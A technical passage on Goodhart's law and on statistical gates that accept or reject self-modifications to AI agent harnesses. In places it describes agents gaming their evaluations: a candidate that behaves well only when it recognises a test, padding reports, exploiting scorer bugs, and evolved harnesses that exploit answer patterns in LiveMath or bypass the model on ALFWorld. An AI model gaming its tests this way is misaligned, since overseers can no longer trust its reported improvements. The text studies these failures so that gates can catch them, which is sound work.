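The winner's shrinking score is the mildest case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here, the measure is a proxy, a score that stands in for what people want.

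*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan form of the law combines. The examples here apply these mechanisms to self-modification.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is the goal plus something else, and choosing the top score also selects for the something else | The best of 50 prompts is partly the luckiest |
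| Extremal | The score follows the goal in the ordinary range and parts from it outside | Versions that run more tests fix more bugs, so the gate rewards testing, until a candidate tests so much that it runs out of time |
| Causal | The score and the goal go together without the score producing the goal | Agents that do more work write longer reports, so the gate rewards length, and a candidate pads its reports |
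| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims manipulates the score | A candidate recognises the test and behaves well only there |

The forms need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it, and the factor of one quarter above is a correction of this kind. That correction doesn't work for the extremal form, where the candidate is outside the range in which anyone collected data, so the team can't use the old relation between score and goal to work out how much to subtract. For the causal form, more data of the same kind doesn't help. The team has to change the feature on purpose, for example by asking the incumbent for longer reports, and see whether the quality of the work changes. A later section covers the adversarial form.

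The harm from selection also depends on how large the errors in the score can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as $M = G + \xi$, the goal plus an error. They find only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. The effect is strong when the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. In that case, among the highest values of $M$, a higher score goes with a lower $G$.

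A bug in the scorer can have much the same effect as a power-law error, even though success rates can't exceed 100%. Suppose one proposal in 200 exploits a bug that adds 30 points to its score, and the rest behave like the normal candidates above. With 10 proposals, there is a 5% chance that at least one exploits the bug. With 500, the chance is 92%, and a proposal that exploits the bug will nearly always win, because the best of 500 ordinary candidates looks only about 12 points better than the incumbent. So the longer the search, the worse the winner is likely to be. Testing each candidate on more tasks doesn't help, because the bug adds 30 points on any sample.

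One defence is to allow only small changes. Developers who train language models on human feedback often penalise the model's KL divergence from the original, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a 2024 paper, argues that this penalty does not solve the problem when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose that under the original model the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new version behaves the same way, except that with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ it produces one of the outputs whose error exceeds $t$. Those outputs alone add at least $\sqrt{t}$ to its average error, while its KL divergence from the original is at most $2\ln t/\sqrt{t}$. If $t$ is one million, they add at least 1,000 points of error, and the divergence is below 0.03. A limit on the average amount of change would let this version through, because only about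 one output in a thousand has changed.

### Qualities the score leaves out

The refusal example at least had refusal in the sum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens to qualities that the score leaves out altogether. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and the score covers only $J < L$ of them. They assume that

- people's utility $U$ rises continuously with every attribute;
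- a resource limit, written $C(s) \le 0$, holds for every possible state $s$, and more of any attribute uses up more of the resource;
- each attribute $k$ has a floor $b_k$ below which it can't fall;
- the score rises continuously with every attribute it covers; and
- the optimiser keeps going until the score is as high as it can get.

Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resource to increase an attribute in the score, so the state would not be final.

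That might be tolerable if the floor were high enough, and the second theorem covers the case where it isn't. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Then for any $u$, however low, there is a floor low enough that full optimisation of the score leaves utility at or below $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

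Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, but the score counts only the first two. No attribute can go below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), its utility is 16. Optimising the score can take it through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility peaks at 20, to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. A team that checked only at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have found that both the score and utility had risen.

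An agent's harness fits this model in part. Instructions compete for the model's attention and tokens cost money, so a well-tuned agent often can't improve on one quality without getting worse on another. In a badly tuned agent, a single repair, such as fixing the editing tool that mangles long files, may improve every quality at once. A dozen proposals also aren't enough to push the gate's score to its limit. The theorem is therefore a warning about long series of changes to agents that are already good, and it applies little to the first few repairs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two solutions, which are to use a score that refers to the full state or to have a person keep updating the score as the state changes.

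A score can cover the right attributes and still mislead by giving credit in the wrong place. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case in which the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at one instrumental goal, a state worth reaching only because it leads to the real goal. Reaching the real goal gives a reward of $M$ but sends the agent back to the start for a very long time. The proxy mistakenly gives $M/20$ for each step at the instrumental goal. If $M$ is 1,000 and the wait is 1,000 steps, pursuing the real goal yields about 1 per step and staying at the instrumental goal yields 50, so the best policy under the proxy never reaches the real goal. Giving an agent partial credit for writing a plan or running tests risks the same mistake.

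Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a series of updates in which the omitted quality is slow work. (Most of their paper concerns what no automatic gate can guarantee when a candidate's behaviour depends on the gate's decision, a matter for a later section.) There are $n = 2k$ tasks and a benchmark that stops each attempt after a fixed time. After $i$ updates, the agent solves $i$ tasks quickly, solves $n - 2i$ tasks correctly but only after the time limit, and fails the remaining $i$. The benchmark sees $i$ successes. The true number is $i + (n - 2i) = n - i$. For ten tasks:

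| Accepted updates | Solved within the time limit | Solved slowly | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In this example, every update speeds up one task and breaks another that the agent could solve, but only after the time limit. The gate doesn't detect the loss because the broken task already counted as a failure. This happens without any noise or gaming. A retention test with the same time limit would miss the loss for the same reason.

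This example is constructed and extreme, since the starting agent solves every task but scores zero. It shows that such a series is possible, but not how common one is. Moser and colleagues' remedy requires little enough extra testing to be worth adopting anyway. The gate keeps the short time limit for everyday decisions and occasionally reruns the tests with a much longer one, which reveals the lost tasks.

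### Over-optimisation in experiments

The standard experiment on optimising a proxy comes from the training of chatbots. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one reward model (a network that scores answers) as the "gold" standard in place of people, and trained smaller proxy models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against a proxy and watched the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of $n$ answers, a simple curve fitted the gold score:

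$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Beyond that point, further selection makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to game the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could. That warning is more pressing now that Chen and colleagues have caught research agents cheating.

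In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues extended the experiment to scores that sum several reward models. They found that the point at which each model stops being useful depends on how the models correlate. A team therefore can't find a safe limit for each component separately and then add the components up. Moskovitz and colleagues instead stopped rewarding a component once it reached its limit, using weights that adjusted automatically during training.

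By 2026, researchers were asking the same thing about harnesses: when an agent's score rises after many rounds of editing, what has improved? Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split the gain into three parts. They build two extra versions for comparison, the original harness with as much computing as the evolved one uses, and the evolved harness with any shortcuts they can detect switched off. With $S$ for the score,

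$$\begin{aligned}
\text{extra computing} &= S(\text{original, more computing}) - S(\text{original}),\\
\text{overfitting} &= S(\text{evolved}) - S(\text{evolved, shortcuts off}),\\
\text{remainder} &= S(\text{evolved, shortcuts off}) - S(\text{original, more computing}).
\end{aligned}$$

The three components add up to the whole gain. Across the 21 combinations of model, benchmark and editing method where the gain was statistically significant, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of it and extra computation for 14%.

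Some harnesses scored well by using shortcuts. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, 21 of the 35 questions used for the search included an option stating that one of the other options is correct but a stronger result holds. That option was the right answer all 21 times. Three different editing methods each produced a harness that picks it whenever it appears. One such harness, built around a very small model, scored 75 out of 124 on the held-out test. It got all 53 questions with that option right and 22 of the other 71. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, the harnesses for the two smallest models reached 100% as rule-based programs that never called the language model.

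A held-out test drawn from the same benchmark didn't expose either trick, because every split contained the same pattern. Choosing the harness by its score on separate validation tasks was also unreliable, raising the held-out score in 10 of 16 settings and lowering it in 6. Excluding ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on held-out tasks than on search tasks in 13 of 15 settings, and in 4 of those the evolved harness did worse than the original. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, the weak effect was usual in these experiments, and the strong effect occurred in roughly a quarter of cases.

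The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 settings and nearly all of the overfitting. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to the running example, the remainder was between 54% and 100% of the gain. But the remainder can include gains that aren't real improvement. In two of the SWE-bench settings, Ding and colleagues attribute the entire gain to the remainder, yet the evolved harness scored below the original on held-out tasks. Selection on noise is a likely reason. The significance test is run on the same tasks used to pick the winner, so a lucky winner passes it. The remainder is whatever gain isn't attributed to shortcuts or extra computing, so it includes that luck.

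The computing share matters for a gate because a candidate can raise its score by using more compute. A harness that makes five attempts will usually score higher than an old one that made one, but the old harness would usually improve with five attempts too. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Every method except the single attempt had a budget of five rounds. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three models.

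| Method | No tests to consult | Tests available as feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five separate attempts, choose one | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Harness evolved over all the tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The right-hand column overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because the tests are also used to pick the successful attempt, and a deployed agent seldom has those tests. The left-hand column is closer to ordinary use. In that column, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the harness it started from, and simply trying five times did best.

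When a harness was evolved on 45 of the 89 tasks, and the best version was chosen using 10 others, the average gain on the remaining 34 was zero. The test could have missed a modest improvement, because each of those 34 tasks is worth about 3 percentage points.

Their results on games are quite different. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite its harness as it played, compared with 43.3 when it refined its play under a fixed harness on the same budget. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 and 21.1 under the same two conditions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room to improve and give richer feedback than the command-line tasks. However, the models adapted their harnesses to each game separately, so the result doesn't show that a rewritten harness would help on a new game.

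*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) gives some evidence that it can. A frozen DeepSeek model rewrote its own harness for several text games, and the result scored 0.98 and 1.00 on unseen levels of two families of puzzles. Zhou labels the 0.98 "best-test", and if that means the best of several versions on the test levels, selection has inflated it. Rewriting the harness gained nothing on NetHack, which was too hard for the model.

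In the running example, the candidate costs \$1.30 per task and the incumbent \$1.00, so for a fair comparison, the gate should give the incumbent another 30 cents per task, perhaps for a second attempt at some of the tasks. If the incumbent then also resolves 65%, the new planning prompt is no better than spending the extra money on the incumbent.

### How far a series of changes can reach

Even a gate that evaluates one candidate at a time is selecting among many, because each accepted change makes further changes possible. After enough rounds, the agent has in effect chosen its current version from an enormous number of possible agents, based on a limited set of tests. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when this invalidates the guarantees of ordinary learning theory.

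The guarantee is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A family of predictors has it if some learner, given enough examples, will with high probability perform as close as desired to the best predictor in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from. The guarantee depends on the family's capacity, measured by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules that classify a number by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $d$ has a VC dimension of $d + 1$. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the existing data, so a gate that rewards fit and flexibility will keep accepting increases in degree.

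Let $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$ be every predictor in every family that the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting changes. Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that learnability survives if and only if there is a finite $K$ with

$$\text{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K.$$

So it isn't enough for each version to be simple. The cap has to hold for everything within reach taken together.

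From this they derive a gate with two conditions. The candidate must beat the incumbent on independent validation data by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, where $\varepsilon_V$ covers the sampling error and $\tau$ is the margin. It must also belong to a family of limited capacity, which the team fixed before looking at the validation data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, which also limits how many changes the gate can accept. If the incumbent fails 40% of tasks, the best agent in the family fails 20%, and $\tau$ is 2 points, the limit is ten.

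As a formula for sample sizes this is hopeless for a language-model agent. The sampling term is of the order of

$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}},$$

for $n_V$ validation tasks and a failure probability $\delta_V$. Suppose the agent may rewrite 2,000 bytes of its harness and nothing else. That is 16,000 bits, so there are at most $2^{16{,}000}$ versions, and the VC dimension is at most 16,000. Getting $\varepsilon_V$ down to 5 points would take about 6.4 million validation tasks, even ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes that each version is the best fit to the training data within its family, which is not how an agent writes a prompt.

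It is still useful for thinking about what to restrict. Before the series starts, a gate can set limits on which files the agent may edit and how long the harness may grow. In one of Ding and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503 by the time it reached a perfect score. A length limit would have left less room for hard-coded answers.

### When a single number is good enough

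A gate that never added scores together would be hard to run because it often couldn't rank candidates. Suppose it compares candidates on five dimensions and prefers one only if it is better on all five. If the dimensions vary independently, one candidate is better than another on all five with probability $1/32$ and worse on all five with the same probability, so 15 out of 16 pairs have no ranking. An aggregate score always provides a way to choose which version to build on next, which a search like the Darwin Gödel Machine has to do at every step.

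Weights also make a value judgement explicit, so people can debate it. A committee that approves the change after looking at a page of scores also trades refusal for success, but at a rate nobody wrote down. If the weights are written down as 0.7 for success and 0.3 for refusal, someone can ask whether one point of success is really worth 2.3 points of refusal, and the committee can probably settle the question quickly.

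An aggregate score also needs fewer tests than either component score to detect a difference of the same size between two candidates. If the errors in the success and refusal scores are independent and each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, their weighted sum has a standard error of about 2.7.

These are all reasons to use an aggregate for ranking. A team can screen 50 candidates on a small set of tasks, use the weighted sum to pick the most promising, and discard its score. The team then tests that candidate on fresh tasks, where each protected dimension must meet its own threshold. Poorly chosen screening weights waste some testing time, but they can't by themselves put an unsafe agent into use.

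Accepting a change on the aggregate score alone makes sense when people would make the trade at the stated rate over the whole range that candidates can reach. This is often true of money and waiting time. A team that would pay one cent per task to save ten seconds can combine the two into one score and accept whichever candidate scores best on a fresh sample, provided that task success and refusal have already passed their own tests. Almost nobody would trade refusal for task success at a constant rate as refusal falls from 99% to 24%, but a gate that decides by the weighted sum applies the same rate over that whole range.

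## Turning several scores into one decision

After candidates are ranked by an aggregate score, the gate must still accept or refuse the top one. The weighted sum in the last section accepted a candidate whose task resolution rate rose by 8 points while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 15 points. Other rules would have rejected it. The rules differ mainly in which losses a gain is allowed to offset.

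### Which losses a gain may pay for

A weighted sum, as the last section showed, lets any gain pay for any loss at a fixed rate. A Pareto rule allows no such payments. The candidate must be at least as good as the incumbent on every dimension and better on at least one. If $z_m(a)$ is the score of agent $a$ on dimension $m$, candidate $a$ passes against incumbent $b$ when

$$z_m(a) \ge z_m(b) \text{ for every } m, \qquad z_m(a) > z_m(b) \text{ for at least one } m.$$

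This rule doesn't require anyone to choose weights, but almost every real change makes something worse. The new planning prompt in the running example makes the agent spend more per task, so it fails a Pareto rule that counts cost, no matter how many more tasks the agent resolves. Sampling error also makes the rule reject candidates that are no worse. If a candidate truly equals the incumbent on four dimensions, each measured score is about as likely to come out lower as higher, so the candidate passes on all four only about one time in sixteen (ignoring ties and assuming independent errors). And no finite test can show that a candidate is no worse at all, because a loss of a hundredth of a point looks the same as no loss.

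A lexicographic rule ranks the dimensions the way a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. With refusal first, the gate compares refusal rates and looks at task success only to break a tie. This assumes that the smallest gain in refusal outweighs any loss in success, which few teams believe. Measured scores also seldom tie exactly, so success would hardly ever count. A natural repair is to treat refusal rates within 2 points of each other as tied, but then the rule can go round in a circle:

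| Version | Refusal | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.0% | 60% |
| B | 97.5% | 65% |
| C | 96.0% | 70% |

B beats A because their refusal rates count as tied and B solves more tasks. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their refusal rates differ by 3 points, which is too much to count as a tie. A gate that compares each candidate only with the incumbent would accept B and then C, and the refusal rate could keep falling by 1.5 points with each accepted change.

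Some clinical trials do something similar, testing secondary outcomes only if a primary outcome has changed significantly (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*). This sets the order of the tests but doesn't determine how much of one outcome is worth giving up for a gain in another.

The remaining option is to give each dimension its own threshold. A loss within a protected dimension's margin doesn't count against the candidate, and a loss beyond it means rejection, whatever the gains elsewhere. Taken literally, this is odd too, since with a 3-point margin, a 2.9-point fall in refusal has no effect on the decision but a 3.1-point fall rules the candidate out. But people can discuss a 3-point margin much more easily than a universal rate for trading one dimension against another.

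Suppose the team requires a gain of at least 2 points in success and tolerates a loss of at most 3 points in refusal. If it somehow knew the true changes, the rules would treat three candidates as follows:

| Rule | Success +8, refusal −15 | Success +8, refusal −1 | Success +0.5, refusal unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (0.7 and 0.3) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Pareto | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
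| Lexicographic, success first | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Lexicographic, refusal first | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |
| Separate thresholds | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

Most teams would probably want the bottom row, because a half-point gain in success is hardly worth the risk of replacing a version people already know.

A team can also use several of these rules in sequence. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) does this to choose training examples from repaired versions of an agent's failed runs. It first discards any repair that falls below a threshold on usefulness or on either of two other scores, which removes repairs that only refuse the task. It then keeps the Pareto front, meaning the repairs for which no other repair is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Finally, it ranks the repairs in that front by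 a weighted sum, with an extra penalty for the worst weighted shortfall. A gate with several passing candidates could choose among them in the same way, and a high weighted sum could not make up for a missed threshold.

### Better on one dimension, not much worse on any

Product testing and agent research have arrived at nearly the same threshold rule. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg work at Spotify, which runs A/B tests, experiments that give the old and new versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Under their basic rule, a team releases a change if and only if

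- at least one success metric is significantly better, and
- every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior.

In one example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played, so that a change can't pass by moving listeners from podcasts to music.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the candidate. Suppose the incumbent declines all 20 harmful requests in a small test and the candidate declines 19. An ordinary test for harm assumes that nothing has changed, and one request is too little evidence to reject that assumption, so the candidate passes. A non-inferiority test assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin. Twenty requests can't rule out a loss of 3 percentage points, or even 10, so the candidate fails until the team runs a larger test.

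Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a similar rule for agents that change themselves and calls it Evidence-Governed Evolution, or EGE. Let $L_r$ be a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true change on dimension $r$. The gate accepts if

$$\begin{aligned}
L_r &\ge \delta_r && \text{for at least one primary dimension},\\
L_r &\ge -\epsilon_r && \text{for every protected dimension},
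\end{aligned}$$

and the candidate meets every hard constraint. Here $\delta_r$ is the margin for a gain and $\epsilon_r$ the margin for a loss.

Spotify's rule requires only evidence that the gain is above zero, while EGE requires evidence that it reaches the margin. The paired comparison in the running example gave an observed gain of 5 points with a lower bound of 0.8, which satisfies Spotify's rule but not EGE with a margin of 2 points.

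*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes Praxa, a harness in which a candidate must stay non-inferior on effectiveness, keep within resource ceilings, avoid regressions on protected dimensions such as authorisation, and strictly improve at least one raw metric. Praxa may report an aggregate score as a summary, but it doesn't use that score to decide what goes live. The gate in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) requires no regression on held-out tasks and also requires that the modified code runs during testing. The second requirement is sensible because an edit that no test runs will look harmless on every dimension.

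Hard constraints suit requirements whose violations would barely change an average. If a candidate deletes a customer's database once in 1,000 tasks, its average success rate may fall by only 0.1 percentage points. Lonkar recommends separate constraints or limits on event rates for such cases. He also recommends enforcing permissions, network restrictions and required approvals with deterministic checks where possible, and never relying on a learned classifier alone to enforce a requirement that must not be violated.

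Suppose the incumbent declined 198 of 200 harmful requests, and the candidate that the weighted sum accepted declined 168 of the same 200. Even the upper 95% bound, an optimistic estimate of the change, is a loss of about 11 points. That exceeds the 3-point margin, so EGE's form of the rule rejects the candidate regardless of its gain in task success.

If the observed loss had been 2 points with a standard error of 1 point, the lower bound would be a loss of 3.6 points and the upper bound a loss of 0.4. The data would then fit both a tolerable loss and an intolerable one. Lonkar calls this outcome inconclusive. The incumbent stays in use whether the candidate was shown to be worse or the test was too small to tell. The log should record which of these happened, because a team that treats them alike may abandon good ideas.

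*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, a 2026 preprint, tests proposed behavioural rules by replaying past cases. In 211 (55%) of the 383 rejections decided by replay, the rule had improved the failure that prompted it but made protected behaviour worse. A gate that checked only the target failure would have admitted all 211. Each round checked at most two protected cases, so 55% is not an estimate of how often such conflicts occur.

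### How the errors add up

Errors from the tests in such a rule don't all accumulate in the same way. Suppose a change can succeed on any one of three primary dimensions, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a candidate without the required gain. If the tests are independent, a candidate that improves nothing will pass at least one of them $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$ of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of primary dimensions, so that each test gets about 1.7%, keeps the chance of any false pass at 5% or less, even if the tests are correlated.

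Protected dimensions need no such correction. Take a candidate that truly loses more refusal than the margin allows. To get in, it must pass the refusal test by luck and also pass all the other tests:

$$\Pr(\text{all tests pass}) \le \Pr(\text{refusal test passes}) \le 5\%.$$

When a change must pass every test to be accepted, adding protected dimensions can only lower a bad change's chance of acceptance. Each non-inferiority test can therefore use the full 5% error rate, and the chance of accepting a change that should fail is still at most 5%. Statisticians call this design an intersection-union test.

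Each extra test that a candidate must pass is another chance to reject a good one. If a gate has one primary and four protected dimensions, and each test independently has 90% power, a good candidate has only a $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ chance of passing all five. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that with ten guardrails at 80% power each, the chance is below 11%.

Their remedy is to share out the permitted chance of missing a good change. If that chance is $\beta$ for the whole decision and there are $G$ protected dimensions, the team plans each test for a power of

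$$1 - \frac{\beta}{G+1}.$$

The extra 1 in the denominator is for the primary dimensions taken together. With four protected dimensions, each test needs 98% power to guarantee at least a 90% chance of accepting a good candidate, because five 2% chances of failure add up to at most 10%, however the tests are correlated. By the usual normal approximation, raising power from 90% to 98% takes about 60% more tasks per test (the next section covers sample sizes).

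Schultzberg and colleagues simulated a harder case, with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, and a target power of 80%. When they corrected only for false positives, their full rule shipped a good change 32% of the time. When they also corrected for power, it shipped one 86% of the time. So a team that keeps adding guardrails without enlarging its tests will reject most improvements, and may well blame the proposer for the rejections.

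Refusing more candidates does not necessarily make the gate's decisions more accurate. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that conservative acceptance reduced regressions in self-evolving agents, but that validation at the time of selection agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. Refusing an update can also do harm if the rules of the agent's job have changed, because the agent may keep following an obsolete rule.

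### Why EGE divides its error among all the tests

EGE corrects for protected dimensions anyway. For the $j$th candidate in a series, with $R$ tests in all, it allows each lower bound an error probability of

$$e_{j,r} = \frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R},$$

where $\alpha$ is the error budget for the whole series. It sets aside an equal amount for checking the evaluator against a more trusted one. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and five tests, each bound for the first candidate gets about 0.3%. The $j^2$ spreads the budget over a series of any length, a matter for a later section. The division by $R$ is what the argument for intersection-union tests would make unnecessary for the protected dimensions.

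Lonkar divides by $R$ so that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every lower bound for every candidate and every dimension is at or below the true change. This guarantee is stronger than a sound decision requires. Suppose a team accepts a candidate and reports a lower bound for each of five dimensions. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, at least one bound is wrong $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$ of the time, even if accepting the candidate was the right decision. Under EGE's allocation, the chance that any bound is wrong, in this report or any earlier one, is at most $\alpha$.

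For the first candidate in this example, dividing by five rather than by one requires about 38% more test tasks per dimension. The extra tasks are worth running if people will use the individual bounds, for example to add up losses over several versions. A team that needs only a yes or no can use the correction that requires fewer tasks within each candidate's tests. EGE's guarantees assume fresh, independent samples and a valid reference evaluator. Lonkar has tested the procedure only in simulation, so nobody yet knows how it performs with a real agent.

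### Two rules built on task success

Some gates for self-modifying agents look at a single kind of score but split the tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had language models edit their own harnesses. The held-in tasks supply the failure logs that the proposer reads, and the held-out tasks stay hidden from it. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the gate accepts when

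$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0.$$

This is a Pareto rule over two sets of tasks. It rejects a candidate that passes ten more held-in tasks but one fewer held-out task, even though the total has risen by nine. The rule guards against fixes that work only on the failures they were written to address. Across three models and three benchmarks, every final harness did better than the initial one on both sets, with overall gains of 3.5 to 40.6 percentage points.

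However, the rule compares raw counts with no allowance for sampling error. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the pass rate of the model GLM-5 on held-out tasks rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one extra pass in 66 attempts (33 tasks, two attempts each).

*Masked Erosion* (2026) works out how often a simplified version of the rule, which evaluates each harness only once, would accept a candidate identical to the incumbent. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a tie on one half of the tasks. By symmetry, each half shows no decline with probability $(1+\pi)/2$. Both halves must show no decline, and they must not both tie, so the probability of acceptance is

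$$\left(\frac{1+\pi}{2}\right)^2 - \pi^2 = \frac{1 + 2\pi - 3\pi^2}{4}.$$

This is largest at $\pi = 1/3$, where it equals one third. Zhang and colleagues add up passes over repeated evaluations, so the result doesn't apply directly. But repetition makes ties rarer, and the formula approaches one quarter as $\pi$ goes to zero. Adding up more runs would therefore not by itself stop a rule of this form from accepting changes that do nothing.

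Self-Harness also merges all the compatible edits that pass in the same round, and the merged harness becomes the incumbent without passing the gate itself. Edits that work separately can interfere with each other. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), combining a harness evolved for functionality with one evolved for safety gave an agent that was both functional and safe on 53.3% of tasks, compared with 56.7% for the functionality harness alone. A gate should therefore treat a merged version as a new candidate.

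Cai and colleagues let losses on old tasks count against gains on new ones, within a limit. Their Two-Gate rule starts by splitting the change in the agent's average reward, which here means its success rate. Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate. Let $L$ be the contribution from tasks the incumbent fails, already multiplied by $Z$, and let $\bar{d}_R$ be the average change on the tasks it solves, which they call retained tasks. Then

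$$\text{overall change} = L + (1 - Z)\,\bar{d}_R.$$

The rule limits the average size of the change on retained tasks to $\delta$. In the worst case, all of that change is loss, so the overall change is at least $L - (1-Z)\delta$. The candidate is therefore sure to be an improvement if

$$L > (1 - Z)\,\delta.$$

If the incumbent fails 40% of tasks and the team tolerates an average change of 0.05 on the rest, the contribution from failed tasks must exceed $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$. Since $L$ already includes the failure rate, the average improvement on the failed tasks must exceed $0.03/0.4 = 0.075$, or 7.5 points.

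In the paired table from the running example, the candidate solved 18 tasks the incumbent had failed and failed 8 of the 120 the incumbent had solved. Its contribution from failed tasks is $18/200 = 0.09$, three times what the condition requires. But its change on retained tasks is $8/120 \approx 0.067$, which is over the limit of 0.05, so the candidate fails. Single runs make both numbers unreliable, since even the unchanged incumbent would not get exactly the same results on a second run. The rule concerns each agent's success rate on each task, which takes several runs to estimate.

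The working version of the rule also allows for errors in the estimates. If the contribution and the retained change are each uncertain by 0.02, and the failure rate by 0.03, the contribution must exceed

$$0.02 + (0.6 + 0.03)(0.05 + 0.02) \approx 0.064,$$

more than double the original figure.

The limit on retained tasks applies to gains as well as losses. If a candidate raises the success rate on a retained task from 80% to 95%, that gain uses up the allowance just as a 15-point loss would. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule, Measured-margin, which counts only losses and subtracts the estimated loss instead of the whole allowance. It can approve a candidate that makes a small gain and breaks nothing, which the Two-Gate rule may reject. This difference matters most when the agent already performs well, because the Two-Gate rule then reaches a performance ceiling, as a later section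 explains.

A limit on the average change can also leave a small group of users much worse off. If a group accounts for a fraction $w$ of the retained tasks, its results can change by as much as $\delta/w$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a group with 10% of the tasks could lose 50 points. Cai and colleagues show that limiting the average change over the worst-affected fraction of tasks would protect every group at least as large as that fraction, but would require more data.

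Their experiment suggests that the tests have to be large. They generated 288 candidate changes to a harness for DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, and asked for a contribution of at least 0.05 and a retained change of at most 0.50. Only two candidates passed validation on 48 tasks per setting. In repeated runs on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the candidates appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agent had generated them, though the uncertainty on those figures is wide. The validation was therefore probably missing many candidates that qualified. The target itself was loose on retention, because with $\delta = 0.50$ a contribution of just over 0.05 guarantees an overall gain only for an agent that fails at least 90% of its tasks. (Wang, Dorchen and Jin also use the name Two-Gate, for their combination of a validation margin and a capacity cap.)

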